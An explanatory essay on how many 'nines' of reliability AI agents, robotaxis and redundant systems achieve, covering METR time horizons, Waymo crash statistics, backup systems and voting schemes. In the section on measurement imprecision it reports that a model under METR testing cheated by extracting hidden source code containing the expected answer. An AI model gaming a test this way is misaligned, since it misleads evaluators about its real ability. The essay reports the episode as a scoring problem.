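METR summarises an agent's ability as a time horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours is expected to succeed half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. The agent usually needs less time, so the horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than how long the agent can work alone.

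To find an agent's horizon, METR pays skilled programmers to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve to the agent's success rate against this human time and finds the times at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

METR published its latest time horizons on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, had an 80% chance of completing tasks that take a person four hours, according to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay that compares METR's figures with data from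 AI companies.

These horizons are imprecise. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026). The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so the results gave little indication of the upper limit of its ability. METR (2026) found that its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it scored cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer, and the people scoring the test have to decide whether that counts as a success.

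Horizons are also much shorter in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* calculates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating METR's trend would give horizons 33 to 41 times as long, or roughly six to nine hours. Part of the gap arises because METR times programmers who are new to the project. A company's own staff could do the same work faster, so it counts as a shorter task. The essay estimates that this makes up to a tenfold difference, which leaves a gap of at least three to four times. Real work is also less clearly specified. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the standard the institute expects of an employee.

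### From 50% to 99%

A 50% success rate is only 0.3 of a nine, so the relevant horizon for safety-critical work is the length of task an agent can complete at a much higher success rate. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to estimate it, which assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human working time. If the agent's 50% horizon is H, its success rate halves with every additional H of task length. It therefore completes a task of length t with probability 0.5^(t/H), which is the compounding formula with minutes in place of steps.

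Solving for the task length t at which the success rate is s gives t = H × ln(s) / ln(0.5), where H is the 50% horizon. For 99% success, ln(0.99) is −0.01005 and ln(0.5) is −0.693, so the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of H. When the failure probability q is small, ln(1−q) is almost exactly −q, so cutting q tenfold shortens the horizon about tenfold. The 99.9% horizon is about 1/693 of H.

This constant-hazard model fitted METR's data reasonably well, but Ord gave it up in February 2026. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who used the more general Weibull distribution, which replaces t/H in the exponent with (t/H)^k. The chance of failing per minute is constant if k is 1 and lower for longer tasks if k is below 1. Hamilton found k significantly below 1 for every AI model, and usually about 0.6.

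The table applies both versions to a 50% horizon of 40 hours, about a working week.

| Success rate | Nines | Horizon if the hazard is constant | Horizon if k is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.3 | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 80% | 0.7 | 13 hours | 6 hours |
| 90% | 1 | 6 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 99% | 2 | 35 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 99.9% | 3 | 3.5 minutes | 3 seconds |

With k at 0.6, each further nine of reliability eventually shortens the horizon by a factor of 46 instead of 10. An agent that can do half of week-long tasks would then be 99% reliable only on tasks of about two minutes.

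OpenAI's figures for its own research are also evidence against a constant hazard. Agents completed 46% of tasks of two to four hours. If tasks of four to eight hours are on average twice as long, a constant hazard implies that agents would complete 46% × 46%, or 21%, of them. They completed 35%. In March, the same calculation would have given 5%, and the actual rate was 13%. Both pairs of figures imply a k between 0.4 and 0.5, though researchers may have kept the hardest long tasks for themselves.

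The hazard may fall because METR's curve combines different kinds of task, some much easier for agents than others, rather than because agents get more reliable as they work. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* found that they get less reliable within long runs. If each kind of task had its own constant hazard, the difficult kinds would lower the success rate on short tasks, while most successes on long tasks would come from the easy kinds. The average success rate would then fall more slowly as tasks got longer, as it does in the data. An operator who used an agent only for the easy kinds could get a 99% horizon well above the average.

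Nobody knows which curve is right at high reliability. METR's formula fits slightly better than the Weibull, but gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull and calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't publish them, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result. It expects the 99% horizons to grow at a similar pace to the 50% and 80% horizons.

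The same analysis puts k for people at about 0.37. A person with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would then be 99% reliable only on tasks that take 1.5 seconds or less. This can't be true of people in general, since drivers go for years without a serious crash. A curve fitted to programming tasks that people often fail is unlikely to predict the rare failures that matter in driving or surgery well, and the same caution applies to the figures for AI.

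### Failed tasks and accidents

GPT-6 Astra's 1.7 nines per physics calculation can't be compared with the seven nines per flight of airline crews, because a wrong answer in physics doesn't injure anyone. A failed task is closer to an accident than a single error is, because the agent has already had a chance to correct its mistakes, but it may still do no harm. If the Mercedes-Benz robot fails at 4% of its tasks, it has 5.4 nines per task against injury if one failure in 10,000 injures someone, and 3.4 nines if one in 100 does.

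Some failures are easier to catch than others. Without web search, GPT-6 Astra failed four physics problems, two of which it wrongly rejected as impossible. Another agent, Claude Opus 5.5, once produced no valid answer. A person would know to take over in these cases. But Opus also drew a wrong conclusion about how fast an infinite series converges, which a user could easily have accepted.

METR's tasks are also forgiving in that very few of them punish mistakes, as METR acknowledges in a list that Witkin quotes in *Against the METR graph*. An agent can write faulty code, run it, see the error and try again. Its score on these tasks therefore probably overstates how well it would do in work like surgery, where someone who cuts the wrong duct can't simply try again.

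To compare people and machines fairly, researchers would give both the same work and count how often each causes harm of a given severity. They would also leave in place whatever normally catches mistakes, such as a colleague or an alarm. Artificial Analysis took a small step toward this by giving its simulated robot a breakable dish. Seven of the nine models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, broke it at least once despite being told it was fragile. To compare the models with people, researchers would have to count breakages per dish handled for both.

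## What does each further nine cost?

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, believes that every nine takes the same amount of work. In October 2025 he told Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that a demonstration that works 90% of the time has reached only the first nine, and that the second, third and fourth each take as much work again. He calls this a "march of nines". Vance made a similar assumption in 2022, that each nine takes roughly one "unit of engineering effort".

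Karpathy recalled that Tesla went through two or three nines in about five years, or one every 20 to 30 months. He wasn't sure of the number, and he didn't say which failures he was counting or over what unit. He distrusts demonstrations because of experiences like his ride around Palo Alto in about 2014, in an early Waymo that drove perfectly. He thought then that the technology was very close, but IIHS dates Waymo's first driverless service for the public to 2020.

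"Work" could mean calendar time, staff, money, data, computing power or miles driven, and these need not rise together. For example, a team of fixed size might spend two years and the same amount on salaries for each nine, but need its cars to collect ten times as much data as for the previous one.

### Data, testing and exposure

A neural network's error is usually proportional to D^(−a), where D is the amount of training data and a is an exponent that researchers find by experiment. Cutting the error tenfold, which adds one nine, then takes 10^(1/a) times as much data. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness et al., 2017) reports exponents between 0.07 and 0.35 across translation, language, images and speech. With an exponent of 0.35, each nine takes about 720 times as much data as the one before. With an exponent of 0.1, it takes ten billion times as much, which nobody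 could collect.

Later work on language models also found power laws, but with different numbers. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found an exponent of about 0.095 for data. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) split the error into a floor that no amount of data removes and an excess above it, which falls with an exponent of about 0.28 as data grows. Cutting the excess tenfold would take about 3,700 times as much data. Both papers measure how badly a model predicts the next word, which is only loosely related to how often it fails at a task.

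Success at tasks has improved much faster than these exponents suggest. The 50% horizon in METR's tests doubles about every 3.6 months. If the hazard is constant, a horizon ten times as long means a tenth as many failures on any short task, so agents gain a nine about every 12 months. With the Weibull curve and k at 0.6, they gain one about every 20 months. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power used to train leading models grew four to five times a year, so each of these nines took roughly 5 to 12 times as much computing. Better training methods and data presumably account for much of the difference. However, these estimates are for programming tasks where mistakes are tolerable, and both curves are guesswork at the high end.

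In theory, choosing the training data well can make error fall faster than a power law. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher et al., 2022) showed that error could fall exponentially as the training set grows, if the set keeps only the most informative examples. Each nine would then take the same amount of additional data, which is Karpathy's claim taken literally. But someone has to find the informative examples first, and for a car that already drives well, most of them are rare events.

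In 1964, long before anyone trained large networks, James Duane, an engineer at General Electric, plotted the failures of complex equipment against its hours of operation. He found that the average time between failures grew as a power of total test time. This fall in the failure rate as people find and remove a system's faults is called reliability growth. Larry Crow later turned Duane's rule into a statistical model for the US Army, now known as Crow-AMSAA, which lets analysts calculate how uncertain the trend is. With an exponent of 0.5, each further nine multiplies the total testing needed by 100. Exponents of 0.3 to 0.6 are common in practice. At 0.3 the multiplier is about 2,200, and at 0.6 it is about 46.

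Bishop and Bloomfield derived a more hopeful result in *A Conservative Theory for Long-Term Reliability-Growth Prediction* (1996). Suppose a fault causes failures at a rate of λ per mile, and engineers fix it after the first failure it causes. The chance that it is still present after T miles is e^(−λT), so on average it adds λe^(−λT) to the failure rate. This contribution is at most 1/(eT), reached when λ = 1/T (e ≈ 2.718). A system that started with N faults therefore has an expected failure rate of at most N/(eT), whatever the rates of the individual faults. Driving ten times as many miles cuts this limit by a factor of ten, or one nine.

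For example, if a car's software began with 1,000 faults, the limit after 271.3 million miles would be one failure per 740,000 miles. Most of those failures would injure nobody. But nobody knows how many faults the software starts with, and the proof assumes that every repair works, that no repair creates a new fault, and that driving conditions stay the same. Duane's slower growth suggests that real projects break these assumptions. If the number of faults were fixed and every repair worked, an exponent of 0.5 could not continue forever, because the failure rate would eventually exceed the limit.

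### The rare situations that remain

All three laws describe diminishing returns. In a system that people repair, returns diminish because the most common faults show up first. A fault that occurs every 1,000 miles will probably appear in the first week of testing, while one that occurs every 100 million miles may not appear for years. Once engineers fix the common faults, most of the remaining failures come from rare ones. Learning from data is similar because a random sample contains many ordinary scenes and few strange ones.

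How much this matters depends on how the rare situations are distributed. The safety specialist Philip Koopman argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that driving has a heavy tail, meaning a large share of the risk comes from a huge number of situations that are each extremely rare. In that case, fixing them one at a time does very little to reduce the risk.

Imagine two cars that each fail once in a million miles. The first has 10 faults, each of which causes a failure once in 10 million miles. The second has 10,000 faults, each of which causes a failure once in 10 billion miles. If engineers fully fix each fault the first time it causes a failure, then after 100 million miles the first car almost certainly has no faults left, and its expected failure rate has fallen by more than four nines. The engineers have fixed about 100 faults in the second car, ten times as many as in the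 first, but 99% of its faults remain and it has gained only 0.004 of a nine.

To improve the second car, its engineers have to fix many situations at once. If its network learns to slow down for any unfamiliar object in the road, they don't need separate fixes for a mattress, a ladder and a loose horse. Karpathy describes the work at Tesla as patching "different pockets of behavior", and the work needed to add a nine depends largely on how many rare situations each patch covers.

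### A nine every two years

Each further nine can take the same effort, despite diminishing returns, if exposure grows fast enough. A fleet that drives ten times as far meets once-in-100-million-mile events as often as it used to meet once-in-10-million-mile events. This gives its engineers a steady supply of new failures to study, so the same team can keep working at the same pace.

Waymo (2024) reported 22 million driverless miles through June 2024. Two years later the total was 271.3 million, about twelve times as many. At that pace, mileage grows tenfold every 22 months. The table shows how long each nine would take under the different laws if data or testing kept growing at Waymo's rate.

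| Law | Exponent | Increase needed per nine | Time per nine at Waymo's growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error and training data, slow case | 0.1 | 10 billion times | 18 years |
| Error and training data, fast case | 0.35 | 720 times | 5.2 years |
| Reliability growth (Duane) | 0.5 | 100 times | 3.7 years |
| Limit of N/(eT) | 1 | 10 times | 1.8 years |

Under each of these laws, every nine takes the same amount of time, even though the miles or data required multiply. Karpathy's 20 to 30 months is closest to the last row. If Tesla's useful data grew about as fast as Waymo's mileage later did, his figure would mean that Tesla's engineers removed faults almost as soon as they appeared. Tesla's data may have grown faster, in which case the exponent was lower.

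Exposure can't grow tenfold every two years for long. Four more tenfold increases would bring Waymo to 2.7 trillion miles, nearly as far as all Americans drive in a year. The pace may already be slowing. Waymo (2026) reported over 4 million miles a week in March 2026 and repeated the figure in its June update. At 4 million miles a week, the next tenfold increase would take about 12 years instead of two. Each nine would then take longer than the one before, unless engineers learned more from each mile, for example by replaying rare events in simulation.

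### What happened to Waymo's rates

Waymo's reports show how its crash rates changed as it drove more miles. The earliest, *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covers 7.1 million miles. The last column shows how much lower Waymo's injury crash rate is than the human benchmark.

| Data through | Driverless miles | Fewer serious crashes | Fewer airbag crashes | Fewer injury crashes | Lead in nines, injury crashes |
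|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 7.1 million | | | 85% | 0.83 |
| June 2024 | 22 million | | 84% | 73% | 0.57 |
| September 2025 | 127 million | 90% | 82% | 81% | 0.73 |
| December 2025 | 171 million | 92% | 83% | 82% | 0.74 |
| March 2026 | 220 million | 94% | 82% | 82% | 0.74 |
| June 2026 | 271 million | 95% | 82% | 82% | 0.75 |

The first row is based on about three injury crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a later comparison of crash types, cites the same study's reduction as 80% rather than 85%, a difference that one more crash would explain. So the apparent drop from 85% to 73% is weak evidence that the cars got worse.

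The rise from 73% to 81% is not good evidence that Waymo's cars got better, either. According to release notes from Waymo (2025), in October 2024 the company began to count injuries of unknown severity, which raised its own total, and to weight the human benchmark towards the areas where its cars drive most. The human rate rose from 2.80 injury crashes per million miles in the first study to 3.97 in the report for September 2025. That increase alone accounts for 0.15 nines, nearly the whole apparent gain. If the benchmark in June 2024 was still about 2.8, Waymo's own rate was then about 0.76 per million miles. It was 0.74 in September 2025 and 0.67 in June 2026. IIHS found a reduction of 81% over only the first 50 million miles or so, which also suggests that little has changed since.

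Waymo's totals combine all its driverless miles since the start, so recent changes show up slowly. Subtracting an earlier report's totals from a later one's isolates the newer miles. The crash counts below come from the percentages and the numbers of avoided crashes in Waymo's reports for September 2025 and June 2026.

| Outcome | First 127 million miles: Waymo | Expected from people | Lead in nines | Next 144 million miles: Waymo | Expected from people | Lead in nines |
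|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 30 | 1.0 | 0 | 28 | at least 1.0 |
| Airbag deployed | 39 | 212 | 0.74 | 41 | 225 | 0.74 |
| Any injury | 94 | 505 | 0.73 | 89 | 519 | 0.77 |

Waymo's lead in airbag crashes did not change. Its injury crashes per mile fell by 17%, or 0.08 nines, which could easily be chance. If Duane's rule applied to all injury crashes with an exponent of 0.5, the overall rate should have fallen by 0.16 nines between the two reports, but it fell by only 0.04.

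The count of serious crashes was three in both September 2025 and June 2026. The reduction rose from 90% to 95% only because the cars kept driving without another one, though this is the one outcome that seems to improve steadily. Even if the true rate had never changed, there was about a one in ten chance that all three crashes would fall in the first 127 million miles. Police reports may also still be pending for some recent cases.

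### The car's limits or other drivers' faults?

A flat rate of injury crashes is weak evidence against the march of nines, because Waymo's cars don't cause most of those crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers are to blame for most serious Waymo collisions* covers the 25 worst crashes through June 2024. In 17 of them a human driver ran into the back of a Waymo, and in three more a driver ran a red light. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* (2025) covers the next 38 crashes that injured somebody or set off an airbag, through February 2025. One was clearly the Waymo's fault and three others may have been.

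According to the newsletter's reviews, Waymo's cars may have caused 4 crashes between July 2024 and February 2025, 4 in the following six months, and 5 in the seven months to March 2026. The last count includes the car that stopped on the freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge. The cars drove roughly 40 million, 50 million and 100 million miles in these periods. The rate therefore fell from about 0.10 to 0.05 crashes per million miles, a gain of 0.3 nines, while total mileage grew about fourfold. That would match Duane's rule with an exponent of 0.5, but with only 13 crashes, and fault judged mainly from Waymo's own descriptions, it could also be chance.

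Crashes that start with other drivers limit how much the overall figure can improve. Of the 183 injury crashes through June 2026, 88 were rear-end collisions, nearly all of them with the Waymo in front. If the cars had avoided every injury crash except the rear-end collisions, the total would have been 91% below the human benchmark instead of 82%, raising the lead only from 0.75 to 1.07 nines.

Waymo's rate of rear-end crashes with injuries has changed little. It had 44 in the first 127 million miles and another 44 in the next 144 million. To reduce the rate much further, its cars would have to influence the driver behind, perhaps by braking earlier and more gently. Excluding rear-end crashes, Waymo's lead is already 0.95 nines.

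Single-vehicle crashes are a better test of the car because no other vehicle is involved. Waymo had two with injuries in its first 127 million miles, when human drivers would have had 34, and none in the next 144 million, when human drivers would have had 38. By the rule of three, that second result supports a rate at least 92% below the human one, or 1.1 nines. The true reduction could be much larger, but there are too few crashes to tell whether it is still growing.

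A Waymo simulation also suggests how many crashes good driving can prevent. The company reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver in turn with its software. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Even a car that never started a crash would therefore have been in about one in six of the crashes that others started. The result depends on the company's own simulator, but it agrees with the pattern on the road.

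Flat crash rates may also hide progress if the driving became harder. In its update of June 24, Waymo (2026) said it had joined up its service areas around San Francisco, begun airport trips and added Atlanta. New places could have brought new failures as fast as engineers removed old ones. In its first 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, Waymo had about 7 injury crashes, or 0.81 per million miles, compared with 0.67 across all its cities. Waymo therefore kept most of its nines when it moved to Atlanta, and some of the work on reliability went into driving in more places at the same level of safety.

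### Counting interventions

One way to leave out other drivers' mistakes is to count how often a person has to take over from the car. Tesla's supervised system drives with the car's owner at the wheel, so each intervention might reveal an error before it causes a crash. Interventions are also far more common than crashes, so a few thousand miles are enough to estimate their rate.

The estimates depend heavily on who counts the interventions. In September 2024 AMCI Testing, a company that evaluates cars, reported that its drivers had intervened about once every 13 miles while testing Tesla's driving software over more than 1,000 miles in California. By early 2025, a website where Tesla owners record their own trips showed one critical intervention in roughly 500 miles, a difference of 1.6 nines. Tesla had released a newer version of the software in between, but the website also left out interventions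 that its users considered minor, and the owners chose their own routes and which trips to report.

The trend within one such data set is also hard to trust. Drivers who come to rely on the system may let it continue in situations where they would once have taken over, so the distance between interventions could grow even if the software doesn't improve. A major update can also attract new testers who look for difficult roads, which could shorten that distance.

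An intervention rate also doesn't translate directly into a crash rate. One intervention in 500 miles is 2.7 nines per mile, while human drivers in Waymo's cities have 5.4 nines per mile against injury crashes. If one in every 500 interventions prevented an injury crash, the car would be about as reliable as a person. If one in ten did, it would be 1.7 nines worse. To find the right ratio, somebody would have to replay each intervention in simulation to see what the car would have done next. Karpathy's two or three nines at Tesla may well have been based on intervention rates, in which case they don't measure how much safer the cars became.

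### The cost in money

No company has published what it spent to add a particular nine, and the public totals cover much more than reliability. Waymo raised about $11 billion from investors between 2020 and 2024, but that money also paid for cars, depots and staff in new cities. General Motors spent more than $10 billion on Cruise before it stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Cruise had put driverless cars on the road but had not built a lasting service, so spending on that scale does not guarantee enough reliability to sustain a business.

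Miles are the easiest part of the cost to estimate. Waymo would need another 2.4 billion miles to multiply its exposure by ten. If each mile cost $1, those miles would cost $2.4 billion, and the next tenfold increase would cost $24 billion. Each tenfold increase would add one nine under the N/(eT) limit, but it would take both to add one nine under Duane's rule with an exponent of 0.5.

A company that tests with an employee behind every wheel has to pay for each mile itself, but once a robotaxi service is profitable, passengers' fares can cover this cost. Karpathy told Patel that Waymo was not yet profitable in 2025. He cited the cost of building, running and maintaining the cars and of the remote staff who help them, though he said he had no inside knowledge of Waymo's system. The first nines are likely to be the hardest to finance, even if the later ones need far more miles, because a company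 has to pay for them before it can carry passengers without a driver.

The faster Waymo expands its driving, the sooner it finds rare faults, but on public roads it finds some of them through crashes. Testing in simulation and on closed tracks avoids this, provided that engineers think of the situation in advance, and they are least likely to think of the rarest situations.

### Can AI make nines cheaper?

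Patel suggested to Karpathy that later projects might not have to repeat the history of self-driving. Much of that decade went into making a car recognise what it saw, and general-purpose models now come with a good deal of such knowledge. A model might recognise a person waving traffic down another road without special training data. On this view, moving AI into a new kind of work would be more like taking a robotaxi to a new city than like inventing one. Karpathy was unsure how much of this knowledge the models really provide, because language models still make many mistakes and have gaps of their own.

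Both could be right about different nines. General knowledge helps most with a system's first nines, because it covers many situations that designers would otherwise have to collect one by one. It may also shorten the heavy tail, if a model can reason about an object it has never seen. But the two general-purpose robot models tested on holding back the bowel succeeded less than 90% of the time, short of even one nine, despite their broad knowledge.

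AI has much more clearly reduced the work needed for one kind of reliability. A formal proof of software establishes that a program has some property for every input the proof covers, and another program checks each step. Experts used to write these proofs by hand, and verifying the seL4 operating system kernel, the core program that controls a computer's other software, took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after repairing faults it found. The properties were narrower than those proved for seL4, so the two efforts aren't directly comparable. Even so, proofs that only a few teams once had the resources to write have become practical for ordinary software.

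Proofs avoid the long testing that makes later nines so expensive. Testing reveals a rare fault only when it causes a failure, so the N/(eT) limit falls only as exposure grows. A proof can rule out a whole class of faults at once, including those that would cause a failure once in ten billion miles. Its cost depends on the program's length and complexity, not on how rare the faults are.

The proof guarantees only the property that somebody wrote down. One of Anthropic's examples shows that certain test programs for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error, but only for inputs up to a set size and for programs that do one thing at a time. Engineers could use such proofs for a car's operating system, the messages between its computers and the code that applies the brakes when a sensor fails. They could also prove that the route planner never sends the car onto a road outside its approved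 list. That might have kept the Waymo off the freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge, if the error was in the planning code rather than the map.

As with learned components in aircraft, nobody can specify exactly what recognising a pedestrian in a dark coat requires, so there is nothing to prove. This limits how many nines proofs can add. If ordinary software faults cause 20% of a system's failures, removing all of them adds only 0.1 of a nine. Removing them would add a full nine only if they caused 90% of failures. Waymo's own errors, mostly stops in the wrong place or for too long, are probably not ordinary software faults.

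In a surgical robot, proofs could show that each arm stays within its limits on movement and force, that an emergency stop always overrides the learned controller, and that the scissors never close until the software has recorded three clips on the tube. The last proof would not show that the robot had clipped the right tube.

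## How can a system gain nines without a more accurate model?

A model that errs once in 1,000 decisions can be part of a system that fails far less often, if something else catches its errors or if it is never given the cases it gets wrong. Engineers can add independent backups, let the system refuse uncertain cases, limit the places, conditions and tasks in which it may work (its operating domain), or give it a safe way to stop or get help. Backups require more equipment and computing, while the other methods leave some work undone or pass it to people.

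### Backups and shared causes

Suppose a channel, meaning a set of sensors and software that can do the job alone, fails once in 10,000 uses. If a second channel fails just as often and independently of the first, both fail together once in 100 million uses, so adding it as a backup raises the system from four nines to eight.

In practice, the same power cut, fog or design mistake can disable both channels. Engineers allow for this with the beta factor, β, the share of a channel's failures that have a cause common to both. If each channel fails with probability p, the pair fails with a probability of about βp + ((1−β)p)². The first term is the probability of a common-cause failure, and the second is the probability that separate failures coincide. With p at 1 in 10,000 and β at 5%, common causes disable the pair once in 200,000 uses, while separate failures coincide only about once in 110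 million.

| Failures with a common cause | Pair fails once in | Nines | Nines added by the backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 million uses | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| 1% | 1 million uses | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| 5% | 200,000 uses | 5.3 | 1.3 |
| 20% | 50,000 uses | 4.7 | 0.7 |

When most failures of a two-channel system come from causes that disable both channels at once, making each channel ten times more reliable adds one nine to the pair, rather than the two it would add if the channels failed independently. A third channel adds almost nothing if the same causes disable it too. Removing a common cause, for instance by giving each channel its own power supply, may improve reliability more.

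Field data suggest that engineers have been too optimistic about β. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance records from six oil and gas installations. It recommends values from 11% for pressure safety valves to 20% for fire dampers, where the industry's handbook had assumed 5% to 7%. With the higher values, a backup adds 0.7 to 1.0 nines instead of 1.2 to 1.3. The rates also varied widely between installations, so even a measured average may be wrong for a particular plant. β is even harder to estimate for software, because there is little operational data, according to *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022).

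### Do separately built systems fail separately?

Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether programs written by different people fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification, for a simple antimissile system that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more test cases.

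Six programs never failed, and the average program failed 702 times, a reliability of 3.2 nines. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post on the experiment. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that two programs picked at random failed together about 13 times in a million cases, compared with 0.4 times if their failures had been independent. A second program therefore added 1.7 nines instead of 3.3.

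About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, four programs compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but not when a computer rounds the numbers. Students at both universities made the same mistakes, probably because some parts of the problem were hard for everybody.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents from several developers and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. A majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, a gain of half a nine. The same voting rule applied to the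 1986 counts would cut failures from 702 to 37, a gain of 1.3 nines. The agents' programs failed less often on average than the students', but voting improved them less.

Voting protected against the worst programs. One program failed 10,469 times, whereas no group of three failed more than 419 times. But voting could not correct a mistake that two of the three programs shared. For example, many agents used the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them, and changing the agent or the programming language often did not prevent this mistake.

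Language models also tend to give the same wrong answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with one third by chance. An operator who treated disagreement between two models as a warning would catch only 40% of the questions that both got wrong, a gain of 0.2 of a nine. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different developers, so models may become less useful as checks on each other as they improve.

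Pairing a person with a model might add nines because the two may make different mistakes. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, considers a laboratory worker who notices 80% of hazards and an AI assistant that notices 70%. If their misses are independent, together they miss 6%, which raises reliability from the worker's 0.7 nines to 1.2. Radpour assumes independence but doesn't measure it, and warns that people may rely too much on the assistant. If the worker grew less careful and noticed only a third of the hazards, the two together would miss 20%, as many as the worker alone missed before.

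### Three ways of sensing danger

Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, has based its case for driverless cars on how much backup systems improve reliability. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) sets a target of at most one accident caused by sensing errors per billion hours. Testing a single system to that standard would take over a billion hours of driving data, or a year of driving by 3.3 million cars.

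One proposal gives a car three sensing systems that use different technologies. The car treats a situation as dangerous if at least two of them report danger. A car that braked whenever any one system reported danger would miss fewer hazards, but it would also brake for every false alarm, which could cause a crash if another car was close behind.

Suppose each of the three systems misses a danger with probability p and raises a false alarm with probability p. Suppose also that any two systems make the same kind of error together with probability at most cp², where c is 1 if they are independent. There are three pairs of systems and two kinds of error, so the combined system errs with probability at most 6cp². If c is 1, the combined system meets the target of one error in a billion hours even if each system errs once in 77,000 hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that on the order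 of 100,000 examples are enough to test each system, instead of a billion.

The whole saving depends on c staying small. The argument for a small c is that the sensors have different weaknesses. Radar works in bad weather but can react to harmless metal objects, while a camera is less likely to react to those objects but works poorly in bad weather. In fog, a camera may miss a car, while lidar, which measures distance with laser light, may detect an obstacle that isn't there.

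This is plausible for many errors, but a few shared ones would undo most of the benefit. If 5% of each system's errors also occurred in another system, each could err at most once in 300 million hours to meet the target. A test of 100,000 hours could not rule out that overlap, because it would probably contain no joint errors. Butler and Finelli of NASA made a similar objection in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that no experiment can establish independence between programs at such high reliability.

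Mobileye still uses this principle. *True Redundancy* describes one development car that drives on cameras alone and another that drives on radar and lidar alone. The company combines the two systems for production. Mobileye says that testing the systems separately can take tens of thousands of hours of data instead of millions.

### A million steps without an error

Backups are much cheaper when the system can ask the same model again. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) built a system called MAKER that votes on every step of a task. They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The small language model they used got about one move in 1,000 wrong,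 so on its own it would have made about a thousand errors.

MAKER calls the model several times for each move. Each call contains only the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model returns the next move and the resulting position. MAKER accepts the first answer to lead every other by k votes. If each vote is right with probability p, and all wrong votes go to the same alternative, the right answer wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1−p)/p)^k).

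If a model gets one move in 1,000 wrong, requiring a lead of two votes cuts the error rate to about one move in a million, and an attempt at the full puzzle would still fail about two times in three. A lead of three cuts it to one move in a billion, and about one attempt in 1,000 would fail. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three, which takes about three calls per move. In theory, tripling the computing adds six nines per move, which is far more efficient than training a model on thousands of times as much data.

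MAKER solved the puzzle without an error. By the rule of three, that result supports an error rate of at most about one wrong move in 350,000, or at least 5.5 nines of reliability, so voting added at least 2.5 nines. If 5% of the model's errors had recurred every time it saw the same position, about 50 moves would have gone wrong. However, the errors were not fully independent, since one move took 18 rounds of voting for no obvious reason.

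The method needs small steps because the right answer must be more likely than any wrong one. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right completes 1,000 moves without an error only 37% of the time, and its wrong attempts will differ, so few votes will match. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, assigning 1,000 moves to each call instead of one would multiply the total cost by about 2.7, and assigning 10,000 would multiply it by about 22,000.

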